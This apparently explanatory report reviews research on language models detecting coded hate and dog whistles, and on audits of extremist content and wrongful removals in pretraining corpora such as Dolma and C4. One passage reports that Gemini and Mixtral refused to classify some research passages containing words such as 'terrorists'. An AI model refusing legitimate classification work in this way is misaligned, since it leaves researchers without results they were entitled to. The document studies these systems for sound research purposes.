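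GPT-3 gave correct answers 56.0% of the time for codes from mainstream politics and 29.4% of the time for codes from the internet. When asked to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the mainstream codes in the glossary and 12.9% of the internet ones. It did worst on transphobic codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included less text from transphobic communities, that many of these codes are recent, and that they often appear as emoji in profiles rather than in posts.

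They also raise the possibility that GPT-3 had memorised articles exposing the codes. If so, its knowledge came from outsiders who had already worked them out, and GPT-3 would be of little help with a code that no journalist had yet explained.

Kruk and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 with newer models and whole sentences. Of their 100 test sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a listed term innocently and 25 contained no listed term. The models had to detect any dog whistle, identify its words and explain its meaning. For comparison, 62 paid online workers did the same task, choosing terms and meanings from a list of options.

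| F1 | Is there a code? | Which words? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Gemini, with examples | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

All the models did better than the workers, but most of the workers were the kind of people who are not meant to recognise a dog whistle. Kruk and colleagues did not test specialists or in-group members.

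The scores fall from left to right because models often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Some pointed to a phrase that was provocative but not coded. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in a small trial by Mendelsohn and colleagues with the phrase "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi salute "Sieg Heil". It concluded that the message was white supremacist but made up an explanation. A wrong explanation doesn't affect filtering when the verdict is right, but a model that reacts to provocative wording will also flag heated text with no code in it and miss codes in calm prose.

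### Judging a use in context

A model that can define the coded sense of "soy" may still be unable to tell whether a particular sentence is about food. Kruk and colleagues therefore tested this separately, using 124 passages containing 13 dog whistles, some used in their coded sense and some innocently. This time they helped the model a lot by giving it a definition of dog whistles, the term, its coded meaning and usually about ten passages to compare.

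GPT-4 did best. To make its answers more reliable, Kruk and colleagues ran the same request up to five times and kept only the passages on which it gave the same answer every time. That raised precision on coded uses to as much as 96.2% but lowered recall. This suited their aim of collecting good examples. A filter that worked the same way would leave in every passage on which the model's answers varied.

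Other models were less useful because they sometimes refused to answer. Google's interface blocked Gemini's replies to some passages with words such as "terrorists" or "groomers", even after the team turned off its adjustable safety settings. Mixtral, an open model, also declined some requests. A developer who used such a model as a filter would get no verdict on some of the passages that most needed checking.

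Kruk and colleagues then ran GPT-4 three times on each of about 100,000 passages from the 7 million that their keyword search had found. The 16,550 passages that GPT-4 consistently classified as coded make up the Silent Signals dataset. About 80% of them come from Reddit and the rest from Congress, and they cover 298 dog whistles.

The team checked 400 of these by hand and found a precision of 85.3%, about ten points lower than in the earlier, smaller test. The drop is unsurprising, because two team members had labelled every passage in that test and thrown out the few they disagreed on, which removed some of the hardest cases. The full set also contains many more terms.

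Some of the errors came from gaps in the glossary. It lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but GPT-4 also picked out Reddit posts that used the word to mock liberals. Kruk and colleagues consider these new coded uses, and counting them as correct raises the precision to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for instance, Congresswoman Cynthia McKinney told the House that people in the Muslim world feared the American campaign against terrorism would become "a war against Islam". GPT-4 correctly identified the coded meaning, but McKinney was objecting to it. This is a minor flaw in a dataset of coded language, but a training filter with the same flaw would remove speeches against prejudice along with prejudiced text.

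### Discovering an unknown code

All the terms in these tests came from an existing list, and a filter that depends on a list becomes outdated as soon as speakers change their words. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a system could discover terms it had not been given. The system received a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in those posts, and had to find the rest.

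They used three collections. One consisted of about 16,000 Reddit posts from Silent Signals, all of which contained a code. Another had about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third had 7 million tweets, of which about 1 million contained a listed term. Because a person would have to check every suggestion, they used a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, called F0.5:

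F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Best F0.5 | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | 5.9% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| EarShot | 23.3% | 5.7% | 4.6% |

Sasse and colleagues describe the earlier methods as scoring below 5% on every collection, although their results include the 5.9% for Reddit. The best of these methods on all three collections was Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so the method looked for the words whose numbers were closest to those of each known code. On Twitter it mostly found variants of the words it had started from.

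Sasse and colleagues' EarShot system compares whole posts instead of single words. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the most similar post. In one version, a language model then lists any dog whistles in these similar posts. In another version, which needs less computing power, a classifier or language model first removes posts that look harmless, and a separate program extracts keywords from the rest.

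Neither version would be practical on ordinary social media. On Twitter, the language model found 60% of the missing codes, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. The other version was correct in 10% of its suggestions but found only 1.5% of the codes. On Gab, it returned mainly open slurs, probably because the hate classifier had kept only the most blatant posts. Filtering for explicit hate is a poor way to find codes, because people use them to avoid being explicit.

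No system found any of the emoji codes. The systems also had difficulty with recent terms such as "jogger", a racist code that dates from 2020, and with phrases that have many innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve".

These scores may be too low. The glossary served as the answer key, so a real dog whistle that wasn't in it counted as a mistake, even though finding such terms was the goal. The language models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. But the glossary may have been in their training data, which would have made the task easier than discovering a new code.

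Another approach is to teach a model how codes work instead of which words to look for. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of disguising a meaning into 11 mechanisms with 33 subtypes. They include altered spellings, words that sound alike, abbreviations, emoji, ciphers and ordinary words with a new agreed meaning. One expression can combine several. For example, "161" is AFA, the abbreviation of Anti-Fascist Action, with each letter replaced by its position in the alphabet.

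They tested this taxonomy on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, of which 44.8% contained coded language. Each model received the same instructions and four examples, with or without a description of the mechanisms. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for coded and uncoded posts, so they aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores above.

| Macro-F1 | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
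|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.839 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.830 |

Two simple classifiers that learn from words or strings of letters scored 0.677 and 0.667. Firoozfar and colleagues kept posts collected with the same keyword from appearing in both the training and test data, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by memorising coded words. A word list has much the same limitation when a new code appears. All three language models did clearly better, even without the taxonomy.

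The taxonomy helped GPT-5.4 most and Claude Sonnet 4.6 very little. Its biggest effect was on ciphers. GPT-5.4 found 95% of the posts that contained one, compared with 59% without the taxonomy. Two older, narrower taxonomies made GPT-5.4 slightly worse than no taxonomy, perhaps because a partial list of tricks leads a model to overlook tricks that aren't on it. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded words, the taxonomy raised recall from 48% to 62% but lowered precision from 79% to 71%.

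These scores measure how well a model recognises coded language, but a coded post need not be harmful. One post in the study uses "161", an anti-fascist sign, and another spells out "porn star" in emoji because TikTok returns no results for the term. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend their method as a first screening step, after which a separate model or a human reviewer would judge whether a post is harmful. Nobody has yet shown how well the two steps would work together.

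### Coded language in Chinese

Nearly all the codes covered so far are English, and most are American. Chinese offers other ways to hide a meaning, because many characters share a pronunciation or nearly do. According to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026), abuse on the Chinese internet has moved from direct insults to sound-alike words, metaphors and code names. A filter that lists the word for "fool" misses other characters that sound the same. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real posts of this kind from the social network RedNote, which showed the limits of current detectors.

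The most detailed results come from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), which studied Chinese reviews of American restaurants and hotels on Google Maps. Some customers disguise complaints as praise or nonsense so that the owner won't recognise them. One example is "newspaper eat". The Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when spoken quickly, and *bao* can mean newspaper.

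Wan and colleagues labelled 7,744 reviews and found coded language in 900 of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best model at distinguishing coded reviews from the rest, with an F1 of 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but only 67% of the reviews it flagged were coded.

Firoozfar and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 800 of these reviews, about half of them coded, without adapting it to Chinese. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 rose from 0.496 to 0.672 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.708 to 0.807. Without it, GPT-5.4 classified only 58% of the reviews correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that detects coded language well in English may therefore do badly in another language. But the reviews mostly hide complaints about food and service, so they are weak evidence of how well models detect coded hate.

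Wang and colleagues tested implicit hate in Chinese. Their own method classified 91% of comments correctly on one dataset, but no method exceeded 75% on the other. One comment their method missed uses no sound-alikes or code words, but suggests that a woman owes her quick promotion to a talent for talking to the men in charge. Wang and colleagues think the positive words about work misled the system, the same problem as with the English sentence about missing umbrellas.

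### Classifying a whole page

A social media post is usually a sentence or two by one person. A web page can be much longer and can quote people the author disagrees with. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, designed a scheme for pages of this kind. Their team at Microsoft objected to sorting text simply into safe and toxic, because that puts a page on suicide prevention together with one that encourages suicide. They used three labels instead:

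- **Safe** pages have nothing to do with the harms in question.
- **Topical** pages discuss a harm without promoting it, for example in a news report or a history of race riots.
- **Toxic** pages promote or commit the harm, for example by stirring up racial hatred.

A page gets one of these labels in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Ideological harm includes disinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalisation. A filter can then remove the Toxic pages and keep the Topical ones. An article that quoted "People from that village are idiots" to report on a feud would be Topical and stay in the corpus.

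Mendu and colleagues built two classifiers. The first is a long prompt for GPT-4o, with an explanation of the scheme, examples and an instruction to reason before answering. They tested it on 491 web pages that two in-house experts had labelled. The second, HarmFormer, is a much smaller model with 149 million parameters. They trained it on about 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled using that prompt, and tested it on further pages labelled the same way.

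| F1 for Toxic pages | GPT-4o prompt, against expert labels | HarmFormer, against the prompt's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Toxic in any category | 0.83 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer scored 0.85 overall, but 0.91 on sexual content and only 0.51 on hate and violence. In that last category, it found 44% of the pages that the prompt had labelled Toxic, and 59% of the pages it flagged had that label. Pornography has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas hateful pages share most of their words with journalism, history and campaigns against hatred.

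The right-hand column measures only how closely HarmFormer copied GPT-4o, not whether it was correct. The difference is clearest for self-inflicted harm, where HarmFormer scored 0.88 against GPT-4o's labels, but those labels scored only 0.69 against the experts'. The experts had labelled only 12 pages Toxic in this category, so the 0.69 is uncertain. For hate and violence, the errors probably add up, because HarmFormer imperfectly copies labels that are already imperfect.

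Many of the errors involve what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which describe a hateful statement or a violent incident without supporting it. The GPT-4o prompt mislabelled some of these as promoting hatred, and HarmFormer was trained on its labels. Most of the pages HarmFormer wrongly flagged were reporting pages. The same thing happened with McKinney's speech in Silent Signals. In both cases the text does contain the harmful idea, and the classifier has to determine whether the author shares it.

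Halevy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and a small Llama model could recognise reports of hatred, rather than hateful text itself, using descriptions of antisemitic incidents from news articles, official records and civil society groups. Precise definitions in the prompt helped most with incidents involving rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while labelled examples helped most with physical acts such as assault. They conclude that GPT-4o has potential but needs substantial improvement. Better definitions might also help a filter to keep such reports, but Halevy and colleagues did not test this.

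On the expert-labelled pages, Perspective had an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.83 for the GPT-4o prompt. Perspective is meant for short comments, so Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score. A single hostile quotation can therefore get a whole page flagged, while an insinuation that builds up over several paragraphs may not fit in any single piece. HarmFormer handles more text at once, up to 1,024 tokens, but the pages that C4's blocklist removed averaged about 1,400.

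None of these scores measures coded harm separately. Mendu and colleagues define Toxic pages as explicitly harmful and do not report how many of the hateful pages relied on implication. If HarmFormer has trouble with hate that is mostly explicit, it is unlikely to do better on coded hate. Testing this would take long pages with coded and explicit harm labelled separately, ideally by people who know the codes.

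### Rare codes and billions of pages

Coded language is far more common in test sets than in natural text. About half the sentences in the tests by Kruk and colleagues and by Firoozfar and colleagues contained a code. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews to measure the natural rate in that kind of text, and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%).

Precision falls when coded reviews are rare, as it did for the invented coded word in the blocking example. In the main test, where about one review in nine was coded, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 77% precision and 79% recall. If that test used all 7,744 reviews, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary ones. At the same error rates, it would find 15 of the 19 coded restaurant reviews but also flag about 167 ordinary ones, so its precision would be about 8%. Detectors of hateful codes would face the same problem, though such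 codes may be rarer or more common than coded complaints, depending on the site.

The methods that recognise implicit hate best are also slow. Wang and colleagues timed several of them on short English comments. A small model took 0.03 seconds per comment, FAID took 1.84 seconds and DuPL took 6.40. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion web pages left after removing duplicates. Processing that many comments one at a time would take about 9 years with the small model, 570 years with FAID and 2,000 years with DuPL. Developers would shorten this by running many copies at once, and part of the measured time was spent waiting for a remote server. But web pages are much longer than comments, which would add time. The ratio between the methods still gives a fair idea of how much longer the slower ones would take.

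Using the large model only on difficult cases saves money. FAID does this, but still called a large model about 0.7 times per comment on average. A corpus filter would have to be far more selective, so the large model would check only the text that a cheaper first step selected. If that step is a toxicity classifier, it will tend to miss coded text, as EarShot's did on Gab.

Mendu and colleagues cut the cost differently. They ran their GPT-4o prompt on 3 million pages, then trained a small model, HarmFormer, on a selection of the results so that it could handle the rest. Three million is about 0.03% of the 9.7 billion pages in the Olmo 3 example. This makes the method affordable, but HarmFormer can learn only from the kinds of harm that appeared in its sample and were labelled correctly by GPT-4o. A code that appears on one page in a million would have appeared about three times in the 3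 million pages.

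## Corpus audits: what filters leave in and what they wrongly take out

Detection tests use texts that researchers picked in advance, while audits sample the training text itself or the text that a filter removed. Researchers then classify or read the sample, which can show how much harmful text survived the filtering and whose writing the filter removed along with the harmful text.

### Extremist documents in Dolma

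*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, August 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what filters leave in. Nikolaev and Mattheis searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's earlier OLMo models. The institute had already used a toxicity classifier on Dolma. Most of the corpus comes from Common Crawl and collections such as C4, so other developers' models have probably learned from many of the same pages.

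Researchers and governments define extremism differently, so the study used three definitions:

- **UK government:** promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do either.
- **Berger:** believing that the in-group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against an out-group. Hostile action can be anything from verbal attacks to genocide.
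- **Schmid:** a form of politics outside the moderate mainstream, with a long list of typical traits, such as being antidemocratic, intolerant and willing to use any means, including violence.

Four language models labeled every document yes or no for whether it met each of the three definitions. They also labeled every document using a combined prompt, which covered whether it met any of the three. A model that applies the definitions correctly should flag more documents with the combined prompt than with any single definition. GPT-4o mini then checked every flagged document. The table gives the number of documents each model flagged, followed by the number GPT-4o mini confirmed.

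| Model | UK | Berger | Schmid | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 587 / 225 | 1,356 / 286 | 1,058 / 241 | 1,262 / 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 / 221 | 373 / 189 | 680 / 233 | 986 / 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 / 195 | 367 / 208 | 329 / 193 | 526 / 241 |
| Gemma 4 | 195 / 150 | 301 / 176 | 205 / 157 | 390 / 217 |

Llama 3.3 failed the consistency test because it flagged more documents under Berger's definition than under all three definitions together. GPT-4o mini also rejected nearly four-fifths of the documents it flagged with the combined prompt. Gemma 4 was the most cautious.

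The first count ranged from 195 to 1,356 documents, depending on the model and definition used. After the second check, the counts ranged only from 150 to 286, but GPT-4o mini made all the second decisions, so the closer agreement may partly reflect how that model classifies extremism.

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition.

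| Expert's reading | UK | Berger | Schmid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes extreme ideas seem normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the ten extremist documents were right-wing, and two of those called for violence. None of the ten was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may remove jihadist material more strictly because many governments ban the groups behind it, though 30 documents are too few to be sure.

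### From 30 documents to 2.5 million

Sixteen of the 30 documents were extremist or hateful, or about half. Two automated checks had left roughly 200 documents in the sample, so about 100 of them were probably real cases. The projection to the whole of Dolma, which has about 5 billion documents apart from computer code, is simple:

- 100 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 2,000
- 5 billion ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 million
- 2.5 million ÷ 10 = 250,000, in case the method overcounts by a factor of ten

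Nikolaev and Mattheis therefore conclude that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of such documents, even under pessimistic assumptions about their own accuracy. The figure of 1 in 2,000 includes hate speech. Counting only the ten extremist documents would give roughly 1 in 3,000 or 4,000.

The small size of the expert sample, 30 documents, affects the result less than one might expect. With 16 hits in 30, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 70%. Applied to 200 documents, that is 72 to 140 real cases, or 1.8 to 3.5 million in the whole corpus. A more serious limitation is that one person did all the reading. Another expert might have classified the partisan and unclear documents differently, and those make up more than a quarter of the sample.

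Nobody measured how many extremist documents the models missed. Reading a sample of the rejected documents would hardly help, because if 1 in 2,000 of them were extremist, an expert would have to read about 2,000 to find one. The table does show that Gemma 4 missed some. With the combined prompt, Llama 3.3 found 280 documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed, while Gemma 4 found only 217, so Gemma 4 must have missed at least 63 of those 280.

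For this reason Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound. It probably measures open extremism much better than coded extremism, since detectors are less reliable on coded hostility. Some of the documents they found mixed codes with open hatred, but a document that relied entirely on codes would be found only if two models identified it, and those models might not detect the codes.

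The extremist and hateful documents each came from a different website, and most of the plainly extremist sites had no other documents in the sample. A blocklist of web addresses would therefore need a great many entries. Some of the sites are also poor candidates for blocking, including a parody encyclopedia and an archive of leaked chats from extremist groups, published by investigators.

An address list could still have removed some material. Five documents in the sample came from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. That suggests about 125,000 in all of Dolma, though an estimate based on five documents is only a rough guess.

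### A text that makes an extreme idea seem normal

The expert classified one document as making extreme ideas seem normal. It reports a 2004 talk by the columnist Michelle Malkin to the Middle East Forum, a think tank, about a book defending the removal of 112,000 people of Japanese descent from the American West Coast during the Second World War. Malkin argued that the country had learned the wrong lesson from that history. She said the government should now be free to use ethnicity and religion in looking for terrorists, and should give special scrutiny to Muslims working in the police, prisons and armed forces.

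The text uses no slurs. It cites opinion polls, wartime orders and the legal definition of internment, and it answers objections. It compares mosques with the Buddhist temples that Malkin says Japanese agents used as organising points. A reader can easily infer that Muslims in general are suspect, though the text presents its subject as national security.

A word list would flag little here, and a quality filter would probably keep the text because its prose is clear. Nikolaev and Mattheis observe that people often write such texts to avoid breaking any rule. Many readers would also reject the expert's label and call the talk ordinary conservative argument. Removing it would take one side of a public debate out of the corpus, but keeping it would leave in a case for treating a religious minority as a security risk.

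Web crawling makes these judgements harder because it separates a text from its surroundings. The expert thought one xenophobic document might count as extremist, depending on where it had first appeared, but that information was missing from the corpus. The expert also could not classify a long polemic about Tamil politics in Sri Lanka and India without knowing more about the local situation.

### Why another audit found 2% to 4%

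In a 2025 study, Mendu and colleagues ran their GPT-4o prompt on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer web corpus, and found that between 2.1% and 4.1% were Toxic. That is 40 to 80 times the rate of 1 in 2,000 found in Dolma, but most of the difference comes from what they counted.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all five kinds of harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
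| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The Toxic pages include pornography, guides to hacking and smuggling, and advice on extreme dieting. Hate and violence account for only 0.2% to 0.3% of pages.

The other audit's rate of 0.2% is four to six times the Dolma estimate, but it comes from a single automated pass with no expert reading afterwards. Gemma 4's first pass over Dolma, with the combined prompt, flagged 390 of 200,000 documents, also 0.2%. The second check and the expert then cut that number to about a quarter. The two audits used different definitions and different corpora, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison suggests that a prevalence figure depends heavily on how carefully someone checked the flagged pages.

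The table also gives a rough idea of what C4's blocklist achieved. Toxic sexual content is less than a quarter as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, but toxic hate and violence is at least as common. C4's other rules complicate the comparison because they removed many shopping pages, which raised the share of everything else. Even so, the pattern fits a list whose most frequent matches are sexual words.

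Topical pages, which discuss hate and violence without promoting them, are 6 to 12 times as common as toxic pages, which promote them. This makes filtering for hate difficult even when no one uses coded language. A filter that wrongly removed one in ten of the Topical pages in FineWeb would remove more harmless pages than the dataset has toxic ones.

### Prejudice spread over many sentences

Some prejudice in a corpus appears only across many pages. If a large share of the sentences that mention a group are about crime, a model may learn to associate the group with crime even when every sentence is true.

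Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, measured this in Common Crawl. They started with 97 words for groups of people and used a small model to set aside other uses, such as "Asian cuisine". A second model judged whether each remaining sentence presented the group positively, negatively or neutrally. To find words typically associated with a group, they compared how often a word *w* appears in sentences about group *a* with its average over comparable groups:

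frequency bias = p(*w* | *a*) / average p(*w* | group)

This score alone mostly found obvious associations, such as "Palestinian" with "Arab". Combining it with the judgements of tone showed that the words most typical of negative sentences about Arabs included "terrorist", "bomb" and "attacks", while "generosity" and "hospitality" were typical of positive ones. Nearly all of these are ordinary words that no blocklist could sensibly ban.

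Dodge and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in C4. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab", and 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. The choice of sources can therefore affect this kind of bias, though it would be very hard to choose websites that balance every group at once.

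Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. "Terrorist" then appeared near "Arab" 46% as often as before. But negative sentences are not always prejudiced. Among racial groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, over 20%, and "supremacist" and "racists" were among the typical words. One of the sentences the method could remove says that three white men attacked someone while making racist comments. Deleting it would make the corpus more balanced, but would also remove a record of racism.

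### Whose pages C4's blocklist removed

The best-known evidence on wrongful removal is the 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues. They grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

They then labeled each page with its most likely dialect. Since they could not know who had written each page, they used a statistical model that estimates how closely a text resembles the English typical of different American groups. The model's developers had built it from 60 million tweets and census data for the places where people had posted them.

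| Most likely dialect | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The filter was nearly seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in White-aligned English. One reason may be that its word list includes a reclaimed slur. Dodge and colleagues note that people find this word less offensive when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does.

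The figures are uncertain because a model built from tweets may misjudge web pages. It could mistake other informal writing, including sexual advertising, for a minority dialect. The blocklist isn't the main reason African American English is so rare in C4. If 0.07% of pages remained after a loss of 42%, the share before the blocklist was only about 0.1%. The rest of the shortage comes from what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects and what C4's other rules remove. The blocklist still does a lot of damage, because it removes 42% of an already small amount of text.

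For identity terms, the audit measured association rather than removal rates. It used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log [ p(term and removed) / (p(term) × p(removed)) ]

A positive value means that the filter removes pages with the term more often than average. Of the 22 groups of terms tested, those for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", were most strongly associated with removal, ahead of terms for race and ethnicity.

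Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read were the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but the harmless pages are still a large loss.

### Seven filters compared

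C4's list is an old filter, and Stranisci and Hardmeier wanted to know whether others had similar effects. In 2026 they published a survey of 55 technical reports that sorts developers' methods into eight kinds, from choosing trusted sources to applying an unspecified "safety policy". Developers reported no method for ten models, including GPT-4 and the 2023 version of Claude. The researchers also found that developers had become less open over time and had shifted their attention from filtering to post-training.

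They then tested seven reproducible filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. In each sample, they searched for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and used its records of each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here means people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in Western ones. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

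| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
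| Quality filter, based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Most of the harm filters removed women's names more often than men's. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe this as systematic, but the difference was negligible for Perspective, and Hatebase removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Pornography explains part of the pattern. Among the Western women whose names the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering.

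The effect on the whole corpus is also smaller than one would expect from the ratios, and most of the imbalance was already in the web pages before filtering. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, which removed the most of any harm filter. The quality filter based on OpenWebText removed more mentions of men and would raise women's share to about 24.7%.

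The filters differed widely in what they flagged as harmful. On these samples, the Shutterstock list matched mainly sexual words, though one of its five most frequent matches, "dick", is also a man's name. The most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hate terms, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", and filtering on the last of these will remove many biographies.

The three classifiers overlapped unevenly. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of those. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who switched from Dolma's classifier to profanity-check would therefore keep most of the sentences previously removed, even though both classifiers are supposed to detect the same thing.

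Quality filters did not make up for these gaps. The OpenWebText filter kept 69.3% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The Wikipedia filter kept even more, either 90.5% according to the published paper's table or 93.5% according to its text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's preprint has the same mismatch.

Both filters were more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an average one. Of all sentences, the Wikipedia filter kept 85% and the OpenWebText filter kept 55%. Many flagged sentences may have been harmless, since the matches included phrases such as "married to". Even so, a developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove abuse as a side effect.

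### Sentences that no filter caught

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), used the same Common Crawl release and added guardrails, which are models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. It compared four filters (the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) with three guardrails (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, from academic research).

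Of 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, MD-Judge classified 2,948 (1.1%) as harmful under the heading "representation and toxicity", a kind of harm that three of the filters are designed to catch. Nobody checked all 2,948 by hand, so the number can't be read as a count of missed hate. Some may be sexual advertising, since the guardrails flagged several advertisements for sexual services that the filters had passed.

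One of the missed sentences is close to coded harm. It claims that the Democratic Party is letting in "massive numbers of foreigners" under "the guise of asylum" as part of a voter drive. It contains no slur, but it suggests that asylum seekers are frauds and tools of a political plot. No filter flagged it, while all three guardrails did. A human annotator still wanted to keep it, because removing it would mean the "loss of some political points of view".

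Two linguistics students annotated 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. That would make the filters' precision only about 11.5%, but the figure doesn't apply to filtering in general, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and such sentences are more likely to be doubtful. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, which is a problem in most work of this kind.

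Some of the filters' mistakes are hard to defend. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape the skin of a wart to examine it. Other systems flagged a story's description of a drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

The guardrails agreed more with the Shutterstock list than with any other filter. On Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, the list scored 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. Two modern language models therefore agreed fairly well with a word list from 2012. They may have been responding to the same sexual content rather than to the same words, but the effect is similar for the people mentioned in the text, which can be removed before training and blocked again when a chatbot generates it.

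### The figures for transgender people and Central Americans

Stranisci and colleagues also compared how often each system flagged sentences about different groups.

| Share of sentences flagged | Shutterstock list | Hatebase list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
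| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

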